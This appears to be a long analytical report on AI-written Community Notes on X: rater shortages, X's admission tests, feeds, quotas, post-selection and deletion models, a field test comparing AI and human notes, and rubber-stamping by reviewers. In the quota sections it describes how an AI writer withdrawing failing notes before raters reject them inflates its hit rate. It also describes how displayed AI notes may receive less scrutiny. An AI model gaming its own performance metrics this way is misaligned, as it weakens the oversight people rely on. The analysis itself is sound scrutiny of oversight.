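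Some Undecided notes are on posts that did not need correcting. Raters said the post did not need a note in half of their "not helpful" ratings of AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. Purnell treats this as a particular weakness of AI writers. One AI note, for example, correctly identified the origin of a meme character but did not account for the post being a joke. However, a smaller share of the ratings on AI notes were "not helpful", so the complaint is almost equally common as a share of all ratings, at 16% for AI notes and 15% for human notes.

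### Sending raters to neglected notes

Giving each of the 7,040 notes ten more ratings would take 70,400 ratings, or 0.2% of those in the sample. That is so few that the obvious thing to change looks like how ratings are distributed. Purnell recommends directing raters towards writers with high verdict success rates, arguing that the rating queue currently ignores a writer's record.

But the queue described in X's older documentation already favoured writers with a good record, and Miller and colleagues report that X prioritises notes by top writers when it notifies contributors. Purnell's proposal would therefore help less than the study suggests.

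The verdict success rate would also be a poor way to prioritize notes in the queue. A writer whose notes regularly split the two camps would keep a high rate, because Undecided notes do not lower it. So would a writer who deletes unpopular notes before raters can reject them. The share of adequately rated notes that reach Helpful status would be a better measure, but it would still tend to send raters to writers who avoid contested subjects, where corrections are already the least likely to appear.

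### How long verdicts take

AI notes that received a verdict waited a median of 6.0 hours for it, and human notes waited 6.3 hours. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.058). A tenth of the notes in each group took about 45 hours or more. Human notes were somewhat more likely to receive a verdict within two hours (16.3%, compared with 12.7% for AI notes). Over the seven months, the typical wait fell from about 7.5 hours to about 5.

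Median waits for a verdict leave out every note that never gets one. They therefore cannot by themselves support Purnell's conclusion that raters have adapted to AI notes and that more AI writing would not slow the process, at least at the volumes of early 2026. For example, after a surge of drafts, raters might go from deciding 20 of every 100 notes to deciding only the 10 on the most popular posts. Popular posts collect ratings quickly, so the median wait would fall even though the share of notes with a verdict had halved.

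The share of notes with a verdict has been too steady for anything that drastic to have happened. Still, how quickly decided notes got their verdicts is a weak test of overload. A better test would be the number of notes that reach 10 ratings within, say, six hours, because it would reflect both slow notes and notes that nobody rates.

Waits also depend on the subject. *Beyond the Crowd*, by Wu, Fu and colleagues, reports a median wait of 17.6 hours for 30,800 health notes. Health claims may take longer to check, which would fit the evidence that raters avoid difficult posts. Even six hours is long enough for a post to collect about half of its reposts, and the wait begins only once somebody has written the note.

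### The supply of volunteers

Community Notes was losing writers before AI accounts arrived. When X announced the AI Note Writer API in July 2025, Indicator reported that the number of notes had been falling for some time and was at its lowest since the programme opened to all users. Indicator later found that monthly active authors fell by 8.4% in 2025, although the number of people writing notes in Japan rose by 8%. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that the share of notes reaching Helpful status had also been declining since May 2024.

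The first months of AI writing did not speed up this decline. In Purnell's monthly counts, people wrote about 60,000 notes in September 2025 and nearly 70,000 in both January and February 2026. Over the same period, AI accounts went from 93 notes a month to about 8,000. Purnell concludes that AI notes added to human notes rather than replacing them. That is a fair reading for those months, but seven months is a short time to see volunteers lose interest, and AI accounts still wrote only a small share of the notes.

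Writers are a small minority of contributors, so these numbers are weak evidence about raters. A rough comparison of rating volumes is less encouraging. Volunteers gave about 7.5 million ratings a month in the data that Goyal and colleagues analysed, from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election, and about 5 million a month in Purnell's sample. The number of notes per month was similar in both.

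If the comparison holds, the supply of ratings shrank by a third before most of the AI drafts arrived. The election probably inflated the earlier figure, and the two studies may have selected their data differently. Still, the spare capacity that absorbed AI notes in 2026 may have been smaller than in 2024.

Relatively few people also give most of the ratings. *Two Fault Lines* found that the most active 1% of raters give 23.1% of all ratings and the most active 10% give 61.5%. If half of the top 1% left, the system would lose about 12% of its ratings. Recruiting ordinary users would replace those ratings slowly, because most people who join rate only a few notes.

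*Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026), which used the public record from 2021 to 2025, found that raters' political leanings become more polarised as their activity rises. A large part of R therefore comes from people who are less likely to agree with the other camp, which is another reason the raw count overstates the capacity to reach verdicts.

The study suggests limiting how much one person can rate, or giving less weight to the most active raters. Either change might make the pool of raters more representative, but it would also reduce the amount of rating that counts. Counting only half the ratings from the most active 10% of raters would remove about 31% of the total. Notes on popular posts could still have enough ratings, but a note that now gets 12, mostly from regulars, could fall below the minimum of 10.

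## How X limits AI notes to save raters' time

X can control how many AI-written notes reach its volunteer raters, though it cannot make them rate more. An AI account must pass an admission test, draws its posts from small feeds until it has a good record, and has a daily submission limit. X's own Community Writer also skips posts that seem unlikely to earn a displayed note and withdraws notes that get poor early ratings. Miller and colleagues describe how the system worked from 2 to 29 June 2026.

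### The admission test

A new AI account submits trial notes that raters never see, and X's software checks the latest 50. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a classifier for harassment and abuse. A model called ClaimOpinion then scores each note by predicting whether raters would find it to the point and free of opinion. At least 30% of the trial notes must outscore the bottom fifth of notes that reached Helpful status, and no more than 30% may score as low as the bottom 5% of those notes.

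This standard is lenient. An account can pass if 15 of 50 notes are decent and another 15 score worse than nearly every note X displays. The checks require a link to open but not to support the claim, so they don't establish that a note is true.

Of the 65 accounts that began the test, 13 never submitted 50 notes, 5 failed ClaimOpinion and 47 passed. The test therefore rejected about one in ten of the accounts that completed it. Of the 47 that passed, 15 never submitted a note to raters. The test keeps out broken software and abuse without using raters' time, but the feeds and the quota have to provide most of the control.

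### Feeds that open with results

The four feeds differ in how much doubt users must show before a post enters.

| Feed | Posts a day | What brings a post in | Coverage of posts with a human-written Helpful note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | Several requests, strongest demand | 24.3% |
| Large | 2,308 | Several requests | 52.5% |
| XL | 6,489 | One request | 70.3% |
| XXL | 24,389 | One indirect sign of doubt | 73.4% |

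The XXL feed has 57 times as many posts as the Small feed but only three times as many posts where human writers succeeded, so such posts are about 19 times rarer in the XXL feed. A writer that drafted a note on everything in the XXL feed would give raters too many notes on posts that don't need them.

X opens the larger feeds only to accounts with at least 100 notes, a hit rate of at least 5%, and no more than 10% of their notes rated Not Helpful. The hit rate is the number of Helpful notes minus Not Helpful notes, divided by all notes counted. For the XXL feed, an account also needs at least 100 more Helpful notes than Not Helpful ones in the past 90 days.

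These limits protect raters but slow down new writers. Posts typically reach the Small feed hours later than the XXL feed, where a tenth of posts arrive within nine minutes of publication. In June, AI writers other than the Community Writer wrote 95% of their notes on posts from the Small and Large feeds, so they usually started late.

### The daily quota

The quota sets how many notes an account may submit each day. It rises with the hit rate, slowly at first and then steeply. In the table, h is the hit rate written as a decimal, so 12% is 0.12.

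| Hit rate | Notes allowed a day | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 300h | 2% allows 6 |
| 5% to 10% | 15 + 700(h − 0.05) | 5% allows 15 |
| 10% to 15% | 50 + 3,000(h − 0.10) | 10% allows 50, 12% allows 110 |
| 15% to 20% | 200 + 6,000(h − 0.15) | 15% allows 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 | |

Doubling the hit rate from 10% to 20% multiplies the allowance by ten. Human-written notes with at least 10 ratings or a verdict have a hit rate of 1.4% (10.4% Helpful minus 9.0% Not Helpful). An AI account with that record could submit five notes a day, the minimum under the ordinary formula.

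Several rules modify the formula. An account that has submitted fewer than 20 notes may submit 10 a day. An account with a hit rate below 5% can use the rate for its last 20 notes instead if that is higher, so a writer that fixes a fault can recover quickly. No account may submit more than five times its daily average over the past 30 days, so an account averaging 20 notes a day cannot submit more than 100, however good its record is.

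An AI account's limit falls to five notes a day if raters rejected three of its last five decided notes, and to two a day if they rejected eight of the last ten. The rule is harsher for human writers, who cannot submit any new notes if at least three of their latest five were rated Not Helpful, according to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), a study of how the programme's incentives affect its contributors. An AI account cannot rate notes, so submitting a few a day may be its only way to rebuild its record.

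In practice, accounts may be unable to use the highest quota. X's developer documentation lists a limit of 250 requests a day for the part of the API that submits notes, and describes that part as a pilot. If the limit still applies, a hit rate above about 16% does not let an account submit more notes.

### What the quota leaves out

The hit rate over the past 14 days excludes notes that have fewer than 10 ratings and no verdict. Miller and colleagues explain that X does not want to penalise writers for covering posts that few people see. This is fair to writers, but it means that writing many notes that nobody rates has little effect on a writer's quota.

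Suppose an account submits 300 notes in two weeks. Raters neglect 200 of them, and of the other 100 they approve 14, reject 2 and leave 84 undecided. X leaves the neglected notes out of the 14-day hit rate, so the rate is (14 − 2) / 100, or 12%, which allows 110 notes a day. If X counted all 300, the rate would be 4% and the account could submit only 12 a day. X also calculates a rate over the last 100 notes, including neglected ones, and bases the quota on the higher of the two rates.

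The quota formula doesn't measure how many ratings volunteers supply, so the quota reacts much more to poor notes than to a shortage of ratings. If half the volunteers left, many notes would get fewer than 10 ratings, and those without a verdict would no longer count in the 14-day calculation. AI accounts could keep submitting as many notes as before while the backlog grew.

The limit also applies to each account separately, and one operator may run several. The 19 outside and X-run accounts still active in June could together have submitted up to 9,500 notes a day, but the actual volume was much lower. The Community Writer submitted notes on about 40,000 posts in those four weeks. Since it wrote 41% of all proposed notes, people and AI accounts together must have submitted around 3,500 a day.

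The steep formula gives writers a reason to avoid contested or complicated subjects. Undecided notes with at least 10 ratings count as failures, even if they are accurate. For example, a writer with a hit rate of 15% on easy posts and 8% on difficult ones can submit 200 notes a day if it covers only easy posts. If half its notes are on difficult posts, its overall hit rate drops to 11.5% and its limit to 95 notes a day.

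The lower success rate on difficult posts doesn't necessarily mean that the notes contain more errors. *The Laziness of the Crowd* found that complaints about missing key points rose with difficulty, but complaints about incorrect information, poor sources or bias did not. An accurate note can therefore still hurt its writer's quota because a short note can't cover the subject fully.

### Choosing posts that can earn a displayed note

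The Community Writer uses a classifier called the Notable Post Model to select the posts on which it uses its quota. The model estimates the probability that a post will receive a Helpful note from anyone. X trained it on past posts from the feeds, using data such as views, replies, reposts, the age of the post, and the author's followers and history of receiving notes. Each training example uses the figures from when the post appeared in the feed, so that the model does not learn from later popularity, which would not be available when it makes a prediction.

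The model is trained to predict whether a post will get a displayed note, not whether it is misleading. A false claim that few people see, or one on which raters always split, counts as a negative example because no note on it reached Helpful status. This makes sense for saving ratings, but it teaches the model to skip the same posts that the quota already discourages writers from covering.

In the XXL feed, the model kept 17% of posts, which accounted for about 72% of the feed's views. It also kept about three quarters of the posts where a human-written note reached Helpful status. The Community Writer does not use the model in the Small feed, where users' requests have already selected the posts.

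Ratings are spread unevenly, and choosing popular posts helps because notes on those posts often get more ratings than they need. *Fact-check?* (2026) studied posts that users had asked Grok to verify. Notes that called these posts misleading had a median of 56 ratings, and only 8% had fewer than five. Similar posts enter the XXL feed through questions to Grok, but the posts in the study were probably more popular than most in that feed, and some of their notes had been collecting ratings for a long time.

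After the model chooses posts, the Community Writer drafts notes and runs them through quality filters. DiResta counts about 240,000 drafts in June, but notes were submitted on only about 40,000 posts, so roughly five out of six drafts never reached a rater. This filtering probably saves raters more time than any other part of the system, and published notes get no less scrutiny, since volunteers still rate every note that passes the filters.

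### Withdrawing notes after a few ratings

The Community Writer can still withdraw a submitted note before it gets a verdict. Every 60 seconds, it collects new ratings of its notes and runs a Deletion Model, which predicts whether each note will reach Helpful status. The model can withdraw a note after three or four ratings if the prediction is very confident, and after five or more at a lower confidence threshold.

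The model is a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of an outcome. Its inputs are the numbers of helpful, somewhat helpful and not helpful ratings, and the tags that raters chose. X supplies these counts separately for raters on each side of the viewpoint axis and for those near the middle, so the model can distinguish a note that only one side dislikes from one that raters across the axis dislike. X trained it on snapshots taken during the first 30 ratings of old notes, so that the training data would be as incomplete as the data the model receives in practice.

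AI notes in Purnell's sample received an average of 55 ratings, so withdrawing a note after five could save about 50 if it would otherwise have received the average number. The volunteers who would have rated it may not rate a neglected note instead, but they do not spend time on one that is likely to fail.

Deletion also protects the writer's quota. Miller and colleagues state that deleted notes stay in the denominator of the hit rate. But a deleted note counts as zero in the numerator, while a Not Helpful note counts as minus one. Suppose a writer has submitted 100 notes, of which 14 reach Helpful status and 6 are heading for Not Helpful status. If raters reject the six, the hit rate is 8% and the account may submit 36 notes a day. If the writer deletes them first, the hit rate is 14% and the limit is 170. Deletion also keeps the six notes out of the count of recent rejections, which can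 cut the limit to five or two.

The gain could be even larger. In Miller and colleagues' formula, the 14-day rate covers only notes that have a verdict or at least 10 ratings, and a note deleted after four ratings has neither. This seems to conflict with their statement that deleted notes count, unless X's code handles them separately.

The model may delete good notes. Three ratings are very little evidence of how people across the viewpoint axis will react, and the first raters may be unusual. Miller and colleagues show that the model becomes more accurate as ratings accumulate, which is why X requires more confidence for the earliest deletions. They tested the model on existing records, but once it is in use, a deleted note collects no further ratings, so nobody can observe whether its ratings would have improved. X could find out by keeping a small random sample of the notes marked for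 deletion.

People still have to approve every note that X displays, but three raters and a statistical model can now be enough to get a note deleted early. The Community Writer may submit a meaningfully different version one or three hours after its first note.

### What the savings achieved

In June 2026, the Community Writer accounted for 41% of proposed notes, 52% of notes with Helpful status and 55% of views of those Helpful notes, but only 22% of ratings. The totals exclude collaborative notes.

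The shortage of ratings persisted despite these savings. Of the Undecided notes from the same four weeks, 54% had fewer than 10 ratings. Miller and colleagues excluded deleted notes when they counted ratings, so a note that the Community Writer withdraws after four ratings leaves the backlog without a verdict. As automatic deletion becomes more common, the share of Undecided notes becomes a less reliable sign of overload.

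AI writers account for all of the 86% growth in displayed notes since September 2025. If X displayed 100 notes a day just before it admitted the first AI writer, it displayed 186 a day a year later. DiResta found that X's six accounts wrote 55% of the notes displayed in September 2026, or about 102 of the 186. Everyone else, including the other AI writers, wrote about 84, so human writers had at least 16% fewer notes displayed than before.

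Miller and colleagues describe AI writing as an addition to human work, and report that 42% of posts with a Helpful note had no human proposal. They infer that contributors saw the AI note, found it helpful and felt no need to write another. That may be true of some contributors, but others may never have seen the post or may have stopped writing. The number of displayed human notes could also have fallen without AI, since Community Notes was losing writers before AI notes arrived. The 86% increase in displayed notes is the net result of a large rise in AI notes and a smaller fall in human ones.

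### Two readings of the 22%

These shares imply that a Community Writer note received on average about 41% as many ratings as a note by anybody else, since (22 ÷ 41) ÷ (78 ÷ 59) ≈ 0.41. X treats this as efficiency, but it could also mean that Community Writer notes reach the public with less scrutiny.

As evidence of efficiency, Miller and colleagues report that a rating on a Community Writer note had a 29% chance of contributing to a displayed note, compared with 17% for a rating on a top writer's note. This figure is a flawed measure of oversight because it counts a rating as productive only if the note ends up on display. It would reach 100% if raters approved everything, and it falls when a volunteer opens a source, finds that it does not support the claim and helps to block the note, even though that work is useful.

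Miller and colleagues plotted how many ratings Helpful and Not Helpful notes had at their first verdict, which gives some reassurance. The usual minimum of 10 ratings also applies to the Community Writer, so its small share of ratings cannot mean that three or four people are publishing its notes. But the curves separate notes by status and not by writer, so they don't show whether AI notes usually pass with 10 or 12 ratings while human notes need 30. The number of ratings also doesn't measure how carefully people checked.

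Early deletion explains part of the 22%, but probably not all of it. Suppose other writers' notes receive 79 ratings on average, the figure for all notes in Purnell's sample, and the Community Writer's notes would too if it deleted none of them. To lower its average to 41% of that by deleting notes after five ratings, it would have to delete about 63% of the notes it submits. It could delete fewer and reach the same average if its remaining notes drew fewer ratings for some other reason, but choosing popular posts should have drawn more ratings.

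Deletion also cannot explain a difference among displayed notes, since those were not deleted. If 29% of the Community Writer's ratings went to notes that were eventually displayed, those ratings were about 6.4% of all ratings on X (0.29 × 22%), spread over 52% of displayed notes. If the share for all other writers was 17%, as it was for top writers, their displayed notes would have received 13.3% of all ratings, spread over the other 48%. Each displayed Community Writer note would then have received, on average, less than half as many ratings as one by another writer.

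The 17% is a guess for writers without top status, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The gap would close only if the figure for those writers were below about 8%. Timing does not easily explain it. Li and Bakker found that their AI writer's notes also drew fewer ratings than human notes (a median of 22 against 51), but those notes usually arrived later, while the Community Writer's are usually early.

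A note with fewer total ratings can still have had as much scrutiny before display, if the missing ratings would have come afterwards. But those later ratings also matter. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, support from raters whose viewpoints differed from the note writer's fell once a note was displayed, most of all for notes that later disappeared. A displayed note with few later ratings has had less of this additional scrutiny.

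The Community Writer may simply have met fewer objections. Its notes get slightly more than their share of views, so people had the chance to see them and complain. Some evidence from autumn 2025 also suggests that raters catch obvious errors. In the Tow Center's analysis, CJR reported one AI note that treated Donald Trump's presidency as having ended in 2021 and another that called him a private citizen. Raters kept both off the site, though AI accounts were submitting far fewer notes then.

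On balance, much of the 22% is a good use of raters' attention, because the Community Writer drops weak notes early and succeeds more often with the rest. But its displayed notes seem to receive fewer ratings, and Miller and colleagues do not report an independent check of their accuracy. To reduce this uncertainty, researchers could use X's public data to compare AI and human notes on equally popular posts, count the ratings each had when it first appeared, and ask experts to check a sample.

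### X as writer, rule-maker and evaluator

X has a conflict of interest. It runs the dominant AI writer, sets the quota that limits competing writers and operates the scoring system that selects notes. The paper that reports the writer's success also comes from X, because all six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X and Grok.

For most of the programme's first year with AI, the public did not know how large X's role was. In *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, Mantzarlis (2025) reported that the most prolific contributor that autumn was an AI account known only by its assigned pseudonym, Zesty Walnut Grackle. In May 2026, when AI accounts were already writing half of the visible notes, Indicator described them as "anonymous bots" and wrote that power was passing to a small group of "hobbyists and researchers". The September paper, the code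 published with it and a thread by a team member revealed X's accounts. In October, DiResta and Mantzarlis reported that X's six accounts had written more than 90% of all AI notes in September.

X had published the notes and ratings all along, so journalists could count the notes each account wrote, but they could not tell who ran the account. Raters could not tell either, because the purple label on the rating form marks a note as AI-generated but does not name X as its author. Raters who distrust X might have checked those notes more carefully if the label had named X.

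Miller and colleagues reply that the Community Writer uses the same public API as everyone else, runs separately from the company's internal infrastructure, and is subject to the same admission test, quota and scoring rules. X has released the writer's code under an open licence, including its prompts, the training code for the post-selection and deletion models, and a list of the accounts X uses. These are real safeguards because outsiders can check the rules for hidden favours and recalculate which notes should appear. Neither X nor its AI accounts can make a note appear by rating it.

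Even when the same rules apply to every AI writer, X has more resources than other developers. DiResta points out that X can search its own platform and run Grok without paying the prices it charges others, which makes tens of thousands of drafts affordable. Poynter's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, a page that follows a journalism institute's AI writer, includes a request for donations because "tokens are expensive". X also forbids API users to train a foundation or frontier model on its content, but one of the Community Writer's two writing models is a version of Grok that X trained on Community Notes data.

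The rules favour AI writers that are already large. To get access to the XXL feed and the live ratings that the Deletion Model needs, a writer must have 100 more Helpful than Not Helpful notes in 90 days. Writers who qualify see posts sooner and can delete failing notes before raters reject them, which makes it easier to keep qualifying. In June, the Community Writer proposed the first AI note on 95% of the posts where it and another AI writer both proposed one, excluding notes it later deleted.

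In DiResta's data, X's notes have a 9% success rate, which is in line with that of other leading AI writers and below that of some prolific human writers. Among notes with enough ratings, Miller and colleagues found a higher success rate for X's notes than for those of other AI writers, but the difference was only modestly significant (p = 0.037). They compared the Community Writer with all its AI rivals combined and did not adjust for cost or for the feeds each writer used. They acknowledge both limits and plan a forum where different AI writers can compete directly.

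## A three-month field test of one AI writer

AI and human writers often choose different posts, so a difference between their display rates may come from the posts rather than the notes. Li and Bakker reduced this problem by comparing AI and human notes on the same posts. Between November 2025 and January 2026, their AI writer submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 English-language posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on about half of those posts, and 42,521 raters gave the AI and human notes a total of 108,169 ratings. A version of the study, *Can LLMs Contribute to Cooperative Fact-Checking?*, is in the 2026 programme of ICML, a machine-learning conference.

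Li and Bakker built the AI writer they evaluated, and both had co-written the 2025 proposal for AI note writing with members of X's team. However, the ratings came from X's ordinary contributors.

The writer used Grok-4-fast to search the web and X for evidence about a post. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, used that evidence to write one in at most 280 characters. Software checked the note's links, length and ClaimOpinion score before submitting it.

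The AI writer declined to write notes for 36% of the posts it retrieved, mostly because it classified them as needing no note. This saved raters some work, but the classification was sometimes wrong. Of the posts classified as needing no note, 39% received notes from people and 8% ended up with a human note on display. So when people wrote notes on one of these posts, raters sided with them about one time in five.

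### Late notes get fewer ratings

X's API offered the AI writer a post only after enough users had flagged it, and by then a human had often already written a note. On posts with both human and AI notes, 66% of the human notes came first. A late note misses part of the post's audience, and contributors who have rated an earlier note may not come back to rate another.

AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, while human notes received 51. The AI notes reached Helpful status 13.07% of the time, compared with 18.02% for the human notes. Part of the gap in ratings comes from differences in the posts that AI and people wrote notes on, since AI notes received a median of 29 ratings on posts where people also wrote notes.

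Li and Bakker also compared AI and human notes submitted within an hour of each other on the same post. The gap in ratings nearly disappeared, with a median of 54 ratings for AI notes and 57 for human notes, and the display rates were 21.6% and 22.8%. Raters therefore don't seem to avoid AI notes, which makes avoidance a less likely explanation for the small share of ratings that the Community Writer's notes receive.

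Only 190 AI notes, or 12% of the total, had a human counterpart within the hour. With so small a sample, the display rate for AI notes could plausibly be anywhere from about eight percentage points lower to four points higher than the rate for human notes.

The delay came from the feeds and is not inherent to AI writing. An AI writer with early access, such as the Community Writer, may now have the exposure advantage that human writers had in this test.

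Another way to allow for exposure is to drop notes with few ratings.

| Notes included | AI notes kept | Human notes kept | AI display rate | Human display rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| At least 10 ratings | 69.8% | 86.0% | 18.7% | 20.9% |
| At least 30 ratings | 42.1% | 64.4% | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| At least 50 ratings | 28.9% | 50.8% | 29.4% | 28.8% |

Thirty per cent of the AI notes never got 10 ratings, compared with 14% of the human notes. If 86% of the AI notes had reached 10 ratings and succeeded at the same 18.7% rate, 16.1% of all AI notes would have been displayed. By that estimate, the shortage of ratings accounts for about three points of the five-percentage-point gap between AI and human notes. This assumes that the notes with fewer than 10 ratings were as good as the others, which may be too generous.

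The equal rates at 30 ratings and above are weaker evidence than they look. A note gets more ratings once X displays it, so selecting notes with many ratings also selects successful ones. Many of the AI notes in that row were also on posts with no human note. On posts with both kinds of note, X displayed 23.9% of AI notes and 27.0% of human notes with at least 30 ratings, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.40). About 270 AI notes with at least 30 ratings were on posts that no human writer had covered, and X displayed about 34% of those.

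### What individual raters preferred

Li and Bakker also modelled each rating separately, on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), because individual ratings depend much less than display rates on how many people rate a note. The model accounts for how lenient raters are and how good notes are, and it lets the difference between AI and human notes vary with the rater's political viewpoint.

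Among raters in the centre, AI notes scored 0.10 higher. That is equivalent to 10 more raters in every 100 choosing "helpful" over "not helpful". In a version of the model that also accounts for how long after the note each rating came, the advantage is

**0.105 − 0.087x − 0.191x²**

where x is the rater's position, negative on the left and positive on the right. At x = −0.5 the advantage is still 0.10, but at x = 0.5 it is only 0.01, and further right the model predicts that human notes do better. The formula imposes a smooth curve on the data, so its values far from the centre are rough.

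The raw percentages show the same pattern. Left-leaning raters marked AI notes helpful 79.6% of the time and human notes 68.1%. For raters near the centre, the figures were 89.6% and 76.8%, and for right-leaning raters they were 73.1% and 67.5%.

All three groups preferred the AI notes, which is what a bridging algorithm should reward. But approval of the AI notes was 6.5 points higher on the left than on the right, while approval of the human notes was almost equal on both sides. Individual human notes may have been no more balanced than the AI notes, because some human writers lean left and others right, and their slants can cancel out in an average. Any slant in a single AI writer's habits would affect all its notes. If that writer supplied half the notes on a platform, even a slight slant would matter more than the same slant in one volunteer.

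The advantage extended to controversial subjects such as politics and elections, where it was 0.11, close to the overall figure. It was largest on health (0.17) and conspiracy theories (0.15), where Li and Bakker suggest that authoritative sources are easy to find. The writer had no tools for detecting synthetic images, and on posts about AI-generated content its advantage was 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

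### Eight ratings are too few

Li and Bakker recalculated helpfulness scores for notes on 663 posts, keeping only raters who had rated every note on a post. This gives the fairest comparison of the scores, because an early note could not gain from a larger audience. AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18.

The difference of 0.03 is smaller than the 0.10 difference in individual ratings. This is expected, because the algorithm pulls scores towards zero when there are few ratings and discounts approval that reflects raters' viewpoints.

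The recalculation also happens to show the effect of scarce ratings. With only about eight per note, display rates fell to about 2% for both kinds of note. Eight is below the effective minimum of 10, so even a note that everybody liked would usually have stayed Undecided.

The median number of ratings on human notes fell from 51 to about eight, roughly a sixth, but their display rate fell further, to about a tenth of what it had been. Average scores fell far less, from 0.24 to 0.18 for human notes and from 0.25 to 0.21 for AI notes. Only the minority of notes that score 0.40 or more are displayed, and many of those clear the threshold by a small margin, so a modest drop in every score can put most of them below it.

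Selection may explain part of the fall, but probably not the selection of posts. On posts with both AI and human notes, the display rates based on all ratings were 13.3% for AI notes and 18.0% for human notes, nearly the same as in the whole sample. The 663 posts in the recalculation also covered a similar mix of subjects.

The choice of raters is more of a concern. As a group, they were about as lenient as other raters and had similar political leanings, but they may have behaved differently on these posts. Someone who thinks a post needs no correction has a reason to reject every note on it, while someone who likes the first note may mark it helpful and move on. Keeping only people who rated every note would then remove a disproportionate number of favorable ratings. This could explain some of the drop in scores, but the published figures don't show how much.

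The recalculation also cut almost every note to a handful of ratings, whereas in a real shortage volunteers would probably still rate notes on the most popular posts. The 2% is therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast for X. It does show that good notes cannot make up for too few ratings, because raters liked these AI notes and almost none of them would have appeared.

### Most raters gave both notes the same mark

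Li and Bakker found 10,345 raters who had rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, which gave 21,978 direct comparisons. Raters gave both notes the same rating in 71.0% of these comparisons, rated the AI note higher in 15.8%, and rated the human note higher in 13.2%. Excluding ties, they rated the AI note higher 54% of the time.

The ties have several possible explanations, which the ratings alone cannot distinguish. The scale has only three marks, so a rater who finds one note good and the other excellent marks both helpful. The two notes may also make the same point with the same evidence. Or the rater may think the post needs no note and reject both.

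A second note on a post takes up more rating capacity because raters have to judge it separately. In most cases, they give it the same mark as the first. The extra work is worthwhile if the second note succeeds where the first failed, or if it is clearly better, but these data suggest that raters usually see little difference.

AI and human notes are even closer in their actual helpfulness scores on X. Across 1,020 pairs of AI and human notes on the same post, the AI note had the higher score 52.3% of the time. When each post counts equally, however many notes it has, the figure drops to 46.4%. Neither result is clearly different from 50%. The AI did relatively well on posts with several human notes, perhaps because the third or fourth human note is often weaker than the first. These scores come from all the ratings, so they also reflect the disadvantage of arriving late.

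In the note-level analysis, the AI had a small advantage in the scores from shared raters, but not in the scores that X itself used to select notes. The analysis therefore only partly supports *Can LLMs Contribute to Cooperative Fact-Checking?*, which describes it as confirming the AI's advantage.

### What raters complained about

Li and Bakker calculated how often raters who were not fully satisfied with a note chose each critical tag, and averaged these rates over posts that had both kinds of note.

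| Tag | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| Incorrect information | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| Opinion or speculation | 22.4% | 26.7% |
| Missing or unreliable sources | 21.8% | 26.5% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one for incorrect information. Raters saw the AI's notes as more neutral and better sourced, but critics were just as likely to call them wrong.

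The "not needed" complaints were often about jokes, satire or personal opinions that the AI had taken literally. It made these mistakes despite instructions to skip such posts, and despite reading the replies to see how other users understood them. A needless note does little harm if it stays hidden, but it still uses raters' time.

These percentages cover only critical ratings, and AI notes received fewer of them. On posts with both kinds of note, roughly 18% of ratings of AI notes and 25% of ratings of human notes were critical, with raters on the left, right and centre weighted equally. That puts "not needed" at about 6.5% of all ratings for both kinds of note, and "incorrect information" at about 4% for AI notes and 6% for human notes. The AI's weakness in choosing posts looks smaller on this measure, much as it did in the R Street data.

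The test measures only whether raters approved of the notes, not whether the notes were accurate. Miller and colleagues write that the AI's "note quality" beat the human average once exposure was taken into account, but "quality" here means raters' opinion of the notes.

Li and Bakker did check the reputation of the websites that the notes cited, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that grades news outlets. On its scale from 0 to 5 for factual reporting, the AI's sources averaged 3.48 and the human writers' 3.21. These averages cover only the 58% of the AI's links and 38% of the human writers' links whose sources the site had graded. A reputable source can also fail to support the claim it is cited for. We would learn more about accuracy from an expert check of even 200 of these notes than from another 100,000 ratings.

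### Why R Street found the opposite

Human notes had a higher display rate than AI notes in the field test, but AI notes had the higher rate in Purnell's R Street study (18.0% versus 8.9%). The two results are compatible because the studies compared AI notes with different sets of human notes.

Purnell's human notes come from all writers on all posts. They include notes on cryptocurrency spam and on posts that hardly anyone sees, as well as notes that defend a post as accurate. Li and Bakker's human notes are all on posts that users had flagged and that the AI writer considered misleading. Human writers succeeded twice as often on those posts as across X. The selection is also very narrow, because in the same three months people wrote notes on about 120,000 posts that this AI writer did not cover.

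Li and Bakker's writer had a display rate of 13.1%, which was below average for an AI account. Purnell's AI accounts had a combined display rate between 17.5% and 20.2% in each month of the field test. Li and Bakker's writer may have chosen harder posts, started later than the others, or written less persuasive notes.

In the field test, the AI writer's display rate of 13.1% was lower than the rate for human notes on the same posts, but higher than the individual rates of 84.7% of human writers on X. Many of those writers have written only a few notes, none of which was displayed, but the AI also ranks above 78.4% of writers with at least 30 notes.

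The choice of posts therefore probably accounts for much of the AI advantage in Purnell's figures. Any writer, AI or human, who covers posts where notes tend to succeed will use raters' time well. Replacing a human note with an AI note on the same post would not double the chance that a note appears.

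## Whether reviewers check AI drafts or approve them by habit

In the field test, raters scored AI notes slightly higher than human notes on the same posts. The scores alone don't show whether the AI notes were better or only looked better to raters who did not check them.

### How to recognise rubber-stamping

Reviewers are rubber-stamping if they are as likely to approve a wrong draft as a correct one. We can measure this by comparing the share of correct drafts they approve with the share of wrong drafts they approve. The overall approval rate is a poor measure of it, as an example with three imaginary reviewers of the same 100 drafts shows.

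| Reviewer | Correct drafts approved | Wrong drafts approved | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the sources | 94 of 95 | 1 of 5 | 95% |
| Approves everything | 95 of 95 | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| Judges only the tone | 57 of 95 | 3 of 5 | 60% |

The careful reviewer approves nearly every draft because nearly all of them are good. The reviewer who judges only tone rejects 40 and looks strict, but approves wrong drafts as readily as correct ones.

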